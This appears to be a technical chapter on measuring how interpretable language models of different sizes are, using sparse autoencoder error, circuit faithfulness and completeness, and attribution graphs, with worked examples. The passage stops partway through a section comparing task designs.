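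The two figures describe the same replacement. If substituting zeros raised GPT-4's loss by 10, for example, the missing 1.8% would be an increase of 0.18. That is small next to 10, but a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase can bring the loss back to that of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute.

The 10% figure is easier to interpret than 98.2%, but it has limits. The SAE replaced the activations at only one point in the network, and replacing them at every layer would probably do more damage. The researchers also ran out of compute while the SAE was still improving, so a longer run might have given a better figure. GPT-4 with an SAE in place could also have the same average loss as a smaller GPT-4 but fail on different tokens. Measuring the effect of network size would require the same figure for smaller networks.

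An SAE can also achieve a good downstream loss with features that nobody can describe. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of each feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small with activations predicted from the feature's token pattern (the kind described earlier), then measured the downstream loss. The patterns preserved more of GPT-2 small's performance than word pairs would, and SAEs with more features, or fewer active at once, did better. Performance falls if either the SAE or the explanations leave something out.

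### A scaling law for dictionaries

The SAEs in this study keep the $k$ most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at $k$ and removes the need for the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. For GPT-4, the researchers fitted a formula for the normalised error with dictionary size $n$:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, in proportion to $n^{-s}$ with $s=0.017+0.042\ln k$. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is an error floor, called the irreducible loss. The formula gives these errors:

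| Dictionary size | Error with 32 active features | Error with 128 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The 16-million row is an extrapolation, because the formula describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. Adding features reduces the error slowly. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many features when 32 are active and 23 times as many when 128 are active. At 16 million features and 128 active, the floor makes up about three quarters of the error.

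The formula only holds when $k$ is much smaller than the number of neurons in the layer, since copying becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number. The floor isn't a mathematical limit. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every possible list of activations could copy the activations perfectly with one active feature per token. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation.

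### Larger networks need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues then trained SAEs on a series of models of increasing size, all with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, and kept $k$ at 32. The larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew (a worse exponent).

If the error above the floor falls more slowly with the number of features $n$ in a large model than in a small one, the gap in how many features they need widens as the error target gets stricter. Suppose this error falls as $n^{-0.20}$ for the small model and $n^{-0.15}$ for the large one (these exponents are invented). Halving it then takes 32 times as many features in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one.

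This is some of the best evidence that larger networks are harder to decompose, because the models came from one family and the measure involves no explainer or judge. The larger models may be harder to decompose because they represent more concepts in total, or because they use more concepts on each token, in which case 32 active features are too few. An experiment that fixes $k$ can't distinguish between these causes.

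*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3, a family of open models. SAEs with 32,000 features, 32 of them active, explained 79.6% of the variance in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 74.3% in the one with 8 billion. The unexplained part is about a quarter larger in the bigger model. These figures come from single training runs without error bars, and the choice of layer also affects the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the variance explained was 71.3% for an early layer, 68.1% for a middle layer and 69.7% for a late layer.

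### Why the error stops falling

An SAE may stop improving because it needs more training data. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active features and three training budgets, measured in total tokens including repeats.

| Training budget | Variance explained, 16,000 features | Variance explained, 128,000 features | Gain from the larger dictionary |
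|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million tokens | 63.9% | 67.3% | 3.4 points |
| 640 million tokens | 65.2% | 71.1% | 5.9 points |
| 1.28 billion tokens | 65.3% | 72.0% | 6.7 points |

The larger dictionary appears to help about half as much with the smallest budget as with the largest. The variety of the text also matters, because an SAE can reuse stored activations several times but can't learn a feature that never occurs in them. With the largest budget, the number of different tokens needed to get close to the best result grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary, from 20–40 million for 16,000 features to 160–320 million for 128,000. A researcher who gives every network's SAE the same text could therefore underestimate how well the larger dictionaries would do.

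According to the fit, explained variance would not exceed 76% even with an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data. This limit is an extrapolation, since the best observed result was 72%, and it applies only to that layer and level of sparsity.

Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. A mixture of structure and noise would make the error fall and then flatten.

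The activations could also have structure that an SAE reproduces badly. An SAE adds up a few straight directions, so it can only approximate a curved surface. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. These and related measures were better than a layer's depth at predicting how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew.

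In a real network, curvature and intrinsic dimension change together from layer to layer, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary. There is less evidence about the floor in real networks. It comes from only six layers in each model, because estimating a floor takes SAEs of at least three sizes and most layers had only two.

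### Features that form a surface

An SAE can also use up its dictionary on a feature manifold, which is a feature that takes a range of positions on a surface instead of being on or off. For example, if a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, an SAE could copy the circle roughly with four features, or more accurately with 24 features that each cover one hour. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs divided the circle into dozens of pieces.

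Their mathematical model predicts when this happens at the expense of other features. It assumes that the network's $i$-th most common true feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every true feature is either on or off, the best use of $N$ dictionary features is to give one to each of the $N$ most common true features. But if each true feature is a manifold whose error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ dictionary features, the SAE must trade off refining a common manifold against finding a rarer feature.

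When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, refinement soon stops being worthwhile and the number of true features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 1,000 times as large finds only about 126 times as many true features. Even a single manifold can have a large effect. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million true ones.

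It isn't known whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues estimate from public SAEs for Gemma 2 that $\alpha$ might be 0.5 to 0.7, and they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres. Together, these values would give the bad case. But when they let the points vary in their distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two dictionary features per dimension. Also, if the Gemma 2 SAEs were covering surfaces in fine pieces, many of their features would point in almost the same direction, and the researchers found few that did. Both findings suggest the bad case is less likely, though the researchers leave the question open.

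### What the extra features contain

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of unpublished size. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
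| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many features in use. The number of dead features reflects the training method more than it reflects Claude. Gao and colleagues kept dead features to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE by changing how training started and adding a term that revived them. In a test on GPT-2 small without these changes, up to 90% of the features died. Two SAEs with the same total number of features can therefore have very different numbers in use.

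Some of the extra features in the larger dictionaries were new. For example, the 4-million and 34-million SAEs had a group of features for earthquakes, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing similar in that region of the smallest SAE. Others, such as the features for San Francisco, came from feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger one.

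Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. To see which concepts were missing, the researchers checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in every $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of features in use. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion features in use to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

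This is one possible reason why larger networks need larger dictionaries. If a larger network has learned more rare facts, it represents more concepts that are too rare for a small dictionary to have features for. However, an SAE that has no single feature for a concept may still represent it by combining other features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State.

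### Larger dictionaries aren't better on every test

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Larger SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and had better explanation scores. But in most designs, larger SAEs did worse on tests of whether a concept has its own features, separate from those of other concepts.

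One cause is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so that both should be active on the word "pig". The SAE can use one fewer active feature by including "mammal" in the meaning of the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature off. The mammal feature then means "mammals except pigs", and someone who reads its strongest examples is unlikely to notice the exception. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features like "pig", so it has more opportunities for absorption. Absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features together.

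Another test uses a classifier that should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on their gender. The researchers ablate the 20 or so features most closely connected with gender and check whether the classifier then identifies professions better. With larger dictionaries, this worked less well for most designs but generally better for Matryoshka SAEs. Ablating 20 features removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline remained when the researchers varied the number of features they ablated. They suspect the decline occurs because splitting and absorption spread a concept over more features.

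All these SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, which can put larger dictionaries at a disadvantage. But a lack of varied data probably doesn't explain the absorption. When Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on more varied text without changing the total number of tokens, absorption rose in the two larger of the three dictionaries they tested.

The size of the subject model can also affect an SAE's score. On the profession test, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. An SAE for a small network could therefore score low because the network barely represents the concept. Researchers comparing small and large networks might then conclude that size improves interpretability,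 when the larger network only represents the concept more strongly.

### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

One control for SAEs is to train them on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* and found that the SAEs could still interpret the networks. For their intervention score, Paulo and colleagues instead used an SAE with random weights on a trained model.

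The result is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still receives real text and its activations still depend on the tokens in that text. An SAE could find a feature that is active on "stop". That feature would be easy to describe and might get a high explanation score, but it would reflect the text rather than anything the network had learned.

When comparing network sizes, the control would be a random network of each size, with the same architecture and the same text. Suppose (with invented numbers) that SAE features score 0.75 in a small trained network and 0.80 in a large one, while the random versions score 0.60 and 0.72. The large trained network scores higher, but training accounts for only 0.08 of its score, compared with 0.15 for the small one.

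Downstream loss can't be used the same way in this control, because a random network predicts text about as badly with its activations as without them. $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are therefore nearly equal, which makes the fraction of loss recovered meaningless.

### Five ways to match dictionaries

To compare two networks, a researcher has to decide which dictionary each one gets. The example below shows how much this matters. The small network has 1,000 neurons in the layer that the SAE copies, and its SAE has 16,000 features, 32 of them active, with an error of 0.30. The large network has 4,000 neurons in that layer, and its error follows an invented law:

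$$0.40\times\left(\frac{n}{16{,}000}\right)^{-0.15}\times\left(\frac{L_0}{32}\right)^{-0.25}$$

The large network is harder to copy in the sense that it has a higher error with the same dictionary. Here is what happens when the researcher chooses its dictionary by each of five rules:

| What the researcher matches | Features for the large network | L0 | Error | Which network looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
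| Dictionary size | 16,000 | 32 | 0.40 | Small |
| Ratio to the layer's width, for both features and L0 | 64,000 | 128 | 0.23 | Large |
| Sparsity, with features in ratio to width | 64,000 | 32 | 0.32 | Small |
| Downstream loss | 109,000 | 32 | 0.30 | Small, with a seventh as many features |
| Share of the network's training compute | 256,000 | 32 | 0.26 | Large |

The networks are the same in every row. The second and third rows differ only in how many features can be active at once, and this reverses the answer.

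The downstream-loss row relies on the assumption that equal reconstruction errors lead to equal losses, which may be false. The same increase in loss can also be equivalent to a larger proportional cut in compute for a large network than for a small one. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2 for small networks but by only 0.1 for large ones. A replacement that raises the loss by 0.1 would be equivalent to cutting the small network's compute to about a third and the large network's to a tenth. If the researcher then compared the features' explanation scores, the large network would have an advantage, because its dictionary is larger and Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rise with dictionary size.

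The compute row assumes that training the large network took about 400 times as much compute as training the small one. In the GPT-4 family, the number of tokens needed to train an SAE grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so a dictionary 16 times as large needs about 6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about 64 times as much compute, because the dictionary has 16 times as many features and each feature reads four times as many neurons. Training the larger SAE therefore takes nearly 400 times as much compute. This rule shows how well researchers can copy each network with a fixed share of its training compute, which is useful for planning but doesn't show which network is harder to copy.

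Matching sparsity is easiest to justify when the aim is to explain what a network does on a particular token, because L0 is the number of features a person would have to read. The total number of features in use matters more for a complete catalogue of the network's concepts. There is less reason to match the ratio of features to layer width, because under superposition the number of features per neuron may change as networks grow.

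A researcher can train SAEs with several dictionary sizes and several values of L0 on every network and publish all the errors, so that readers could apply whichever rule fits their question instead of relying on one. Each SAE would need to be trained on enough varied text to get close to its best result, and the reported dictionary sizes should count only the features in use. Gao and colleagues did part of this for the GPT-4 family by varying the dictionary size at one value of L0. Repeating their experiment at several values would show whether larger networks still need larger dictionaries when more features can be active at once.

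## How much of a behaviour does a circuit recover?

A sparse replacement has to work on any text, while a circuit only has to account for one behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of that behaviour that remains when researchers ablate the rest of the network. If larger networks needed larger circuits for the same behaviour, that would be evidence that they are harder to interpret, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's written descriptions.

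### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose a language model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The model gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb. Let $m$ be this logit difference, averaged over many such prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two measures:

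$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, $\bar C$ is everything else with the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all its parts ablated. Here is an invented example:

| What is still running | Logit difference |
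|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.3 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.2 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.80, and its completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.20. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because nothing outside it can do the task. Minimality requires that the circuit have no unnecessary parts. It is usually measured by the circuit's share of the network, which is 2% for a circuit with 200 of 10,000 parts.

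Some studies leave out the ablated baseline and divide 3.3 by 4.0, which gives 0.83. This ratio is close to 0.80 because the ablated model has almost no preference between the verbs. If the ablated model had a logit difference of 2.0, the ratio would still be 0.83, but the circuit's faithfulness would be only 0.65.

Completeness matters because networks often have redundant parts. Suppose either of two attention heads can pass on the fact that the subject is plural. A circuit that includes only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the rest of the model can still do the task using the other head when the researcher ablates the circuit. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test, which *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* sets out. The researcher removes the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and the full model, and the circuit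 is complete if $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$, where $F$ is performance on the task. The circuit with only one of the heads fails this test, because removing that head greatly reduces the circuit's performance but not the full model's.

A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million possible sets $K$, so in practice researchers search for bad ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that need no such search. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tries to find the spare parts by combining ablation with restoring normal activity. If two heads can each do the same job, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so ablation misses the pair. Restoring either head's normal activity in a run on a misleading input brings back the right answer. Ablation does reveal two parts that work only together, which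 restoring one part at a time would miss.

### Counting the size of a circuit

The whole network has a faithfulness of 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Plotting the behaviour recovered against the number of parts in the circuit is more informative. Researchers can then compare two networks by how many parts each needs to recover the same amount.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, each model saw a sequence of random words, then the first few words again, and had to produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, which tests a network's connections one at a time and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Each connection runs between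 two components, which can be attention heads or MLPs, the feedforward blocks in every layer. The fourth column below is the share multiplied by the total.

| Model | Connections in the network | Share in the circuit | Connections in the circuit | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 0.42 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 0.92 |
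| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 0.96 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 0.88 |

The circuit's share of the network in the largest model is an eleventh of its share in the smallest, but the circuit has more than five times as many connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the fall in share as circuits becoming sparser with scale. For a reader interested in how much there is to understand, the number of connections is the relevant measure, and it grows with scale.

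The share is the worse measure for this purpose because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The largest Pythia model here has eight times as many attention heads as the smallest and 61 times as many connections, so a circuit of 410 connections would be 31% of the smallest model and 0.5% of the largest. The share does indicate how much of the network a researcher can ignore on this task.

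Component counts are also hard to compare across model sizes, because the components differ. Each connection carries a list of 2,048 numbers in the largest model and 512 in the smallest. Two networks could have circuits with the same number of components even though each component in the larger network does more and is harder to describe.

The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters are the fairest to compare because they have the same number of layers, heads and connections. The larger model has the smaller circuit. However, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each model, and the larger model's was one step higher on their grid. One step typically changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between these two circuits. The larger model's circuit also matched its network's predictions less closely. With a threshold one step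 lower, the larger model might have had the larger circuit.

Reporting the whole curve avoids this problem, but a summary of the curve can bring it back. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora and colleagues used, averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit shares from 0% to 100%. On Llama 3.1, choosing connections at random scored 0.74, and the two best methods averaged 0.08 over five tasks. A circuit whose faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 at 1% of the connections would score 0.01, and one that jumps at 0.1% would score 0.001. These scores are almost equal, though the first circuit is ten times as large.

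### The choice of ablation changes the score

There are many ways to ablate everything outside a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) takes as its main case a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference between the two names. They got this figure by replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts that contained three different names.

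Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Rises, to a median well over 100% |
| Use the activity on one other prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average (mean ablation) | Falls |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Falls |
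| Compute the average from more prompts | Rises |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by another | Rises |

The percentage recovered can depend heavily on whether we average before or after dividing. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts were 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's were 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the averages would give 89%, but averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, would give 138%. Some real prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on most individual prompts.

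A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The parts left out of the circuit therefore weaken the model's preference for that answer, and the circuit doesn't explain this effect, so such a score is not better than one of 87%.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activity with averages, its accuracy was about a third, which is chance. When they replaced it with activity from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The fully ablated baseline $m(\varnothing)$ therefore depends on the replacement method, and so does any score that uses it.

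There is also not always a single correct circuit to find, because which connections matter can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew what every part did. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection counts as unnecessary. Setting the activity to zero removes the positions, and the connection counts as essential. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the methods. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation is part of the task. Zero ablation is the right choice if the behaviour being studied includes finding the positions.

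An ablation that is mild for a small network may be severe for a large one, which complicates comparisons across size. Bayat Makou and colleagues added further connections to a small core that their circuits shared. In the three largest models, this raised accuracy by 0.45 to 0.76 with resample ablation but by less than 0.005 with zero ablation, under which the circuits hardly worked. In the model with 160 million parameters, the added connections still helped with zero ablation.

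### Many circuits for one mechanism

The shared core comes from an experiment that tested whether a task has only one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on the copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture. They ran each search three times, using new words each time, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

Each of the 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. This test is fairly easy to pass, because random connections seldom form a path from the input to the output. Ablating the circuits gave more convincing evidence, reducing accuracy to zero for 69 of them and to under half a percent for the other six.

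Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but the researchers concluded that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. Connections that appeared for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% as much as on their own in the smallest model, and 97% as much in the largest. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests did detect the difference there.

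Repeated searches found less consistent circuits in larger models. In the smallest model, 68–73% of a circuit's connections turned up in all three searches on the same band, compared with 21–27% in the largest. A circuit from one search still worked almost equally well on the words from another. Larger networks seem to have more routes for the same computation, but the comparison covers only five models, which also differ in their layers and heads, so it can't establish that size is the cause. If size is the cause, a reader learns less about a large network than about a small one from a diagram of a single circuit, even if both diagrams have the same faithfulness.

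Whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges can even reverse the trend with model size. The strictest shared core consists of the connections that ACDC chose in all five conditions. The researchers report that keeping only those connections gives an accuracy of about 0.30 in the smallest model and 0.12 in the largest. Many studies instead ablate nodes, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. With that method, the same core has an accuracy of about 0.5 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest. Some of this rise occurs because the smallest model is poor at copying even when intact, but the largest model's 0.97 comes mostly from connections outside the core.

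Ablating edges gave a higher score than ablating nodes in the GPT-2 circuit, but it gives a lower one here. This may be because some of GPT-2's extra connections work against the right answer, so removing them raises the logit difference. Since the difference between the two methods can go in either direction, a researcher can't correct for the choice of method with a fixed adjustment.

The search method also affects the size of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a faster method, EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all connections at once. With as many connections as ACDC's circuits, its circuits had an accuracy of 0.24 in the smallest model and 0.02 in the largest. To reach half the accuracy of the full model, EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 times as many connections as ACDC's in the smallest model and 5 times as many in the largest. Using only EAP-IG would therefore make circuits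 appear to grow much more steeply with model size. ACDC might have missed smaller circuits too, so the size of any circuit found is an upper limit on what the behaviour requires.

### Circuits made of neurons

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated things. Researchers who wanted smaller parts have mostly used SAE features, but comparing networks then depends on how they match the dictionaries. Arora and colleagues at Transluce looked for circuits among the network's own neurons.

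The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" must be followed by "have", not "has". For each kind, a circuit was chosen using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. The circuit consisted of the neurons with the highest estimated influence on the answer.

An MLP expands its input into a long list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result into its output. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had mostly used positions in the output as the neurons. Circuits made from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of estimating influence, needs one backward pass through the network, where the usual method took ten. Using the inner activations and RelP together, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness,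 and the circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

If anything, the comparison favours the SAEs, because Arora and colleagues allowed an SAE's reconstruction error into a circuit as a node of its own. Some of an SAE circuit's faithfulness may therefore come from a node that has no interpretation.

The small count of 200 neurons covers only the MLPs, not the attention heads, and the connections are far more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. For one question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method picked 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 of them by hand, choosing those whose descriptions made sense. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. The researchers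 concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They drew the same curves for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in both models neurons stayed competitive with SAE features. Such curves could show how many neurons a small and a large model need for the same faithfulness, without having to match SAE dictionaries between the models. The comparison would still depend on the ablation and the scoring method, and would assume that a neuron in the larger model is no harder to understand than one in the smaller.

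### Attribution graphs and error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits out of learned features. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs activations, their cross-layer transcoder imitates what MLPs do. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

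Because a copy that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining particular answers, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt by adding the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. These corrections appear as error nodes in the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so the graph does not show what produced them.

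With the corrections added, the graph's output always equals the model's. Its faithfulness in the earlier sense would be 1 even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so the researchers need other measures. The graph replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at error nodes. The graph completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. Higher is better for both scores, unlike for the completeness of a circuit.

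Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the tokens and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.7\times0.8$, or 0.56. The completeness score is the weighted average of the non-error fractions, 0.7 for the output (weight 1) and 0.8 for the feature (weight 0.7), which is 0.74.

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores matters when comparing shallow and deep networks. If every node gets 90% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.90 at any depth. The replacement score falls with each step, to 0.59 for chains of five steps and 0.35 for chains of ten. A larger network that reasons in longer chains could therefore have a much lower replacement score even if its transcoder is just as good at each step.

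Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and with 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. Comparing the two models by their graph scores would again require choosing how to match the dictionaries, and also how much to prune the graphs. The default pruning settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

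The scores also leave out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that token. Choosing which token to attend to is a large part of closing a string, and a graph could score well without explaining that choice. Neither score measures whether the network uses the mechanism in the graph. To test this, the researchers changed the activity of features, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a plan to report both scores for graphs of Gemma 2 2B, along with the effects of ablating the graphs' features.

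### One behaviour and the whole network

High recovery shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the prompts tested, under the ablation used, but it doesn't show what else the circuit's parts do. For example, two networks might each have a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement with a faithfulness of 0.95, but the neurons might do nothing else in the first network and take part in 50 other behaviours in the second. The second network would be much harder to understand as a whole, and somebody who edited those neurons would change behaviours they hadn't studied. The result for one behaviour can also be unrepresentative, so a comparison of networks depends on which behaviours the researcher tests at each size.

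*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the gap between one behaviour and all of them. The researchers studied ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages of about 40 words. They measured how much of a model's full set of next-token probabilities subgraphs of 26 different sizes could reproduce, rather than choosing a task.

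About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the subgraph reproduced the top 40–60% of the probability, and going beyond that took about ten times as many connections. Connections are counted separately at each token, so a 100-token text in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million, and 1% of that is 50,000.

The search was fast and approximate, so smaller subgraphs may exist. It also does not name the parts. The smallest subgraphs mostly reflected simple statistics, such as how common each word is, so a tiny subgraph can recover some of the model's behaviour without containing much of what the model has learned.

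The models needed more connections on text where their next-token predictions were less certain. A larger model's predictions are usually more certain on the same text, so it could need a smaller share of its connections even if its workings were no simpler.

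## Should every model be given the same task?

Researchers can choose the behaviours for comparing small and large networks in three main ways.

In a fixed-task design, every model gets the same prompts. This shows whether the same behaviour is harder to explain in a larger network. But larger models are usually better at the task, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of better performance.

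In an accuracy-matched design, the researcher adjusts the difficulty until every model reaches the same accuracy, or keeps only the questions each model gets right. This shows whether a larger network is harder to explain when both do their job equally well. However, the questions now differ between models, and one set may require more computation than the other. (Researchers can also match the loss on ordinary text, as in the comparison of weight-sparse networks in a later section.)

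In an ability-edge design, each model gets the hardest task it can do. This is the most useful design for someone who wants to understand what a new model can do that older ones couldn't. But it can't distinguish a network that is hard to understand from a task that takes many steps.

### Two models under the three designs

Suppose researchers look for the smallest set of neurons that reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 on each of four arithmetic tasks. The numbers are invented.

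| Task | Small model: accuracy | Small model: neurons in circuit | Large model: accuracy | Large model: neurons in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit addition | 95% | 150 | 100% | 90 |
| Two-digit addition | 70% | 400 | 99% | 100 |
| Four-digit addition | 2% | none | 95% | 250 |
| Multi-step word problem | 0% | none | 70% | 3,000 |

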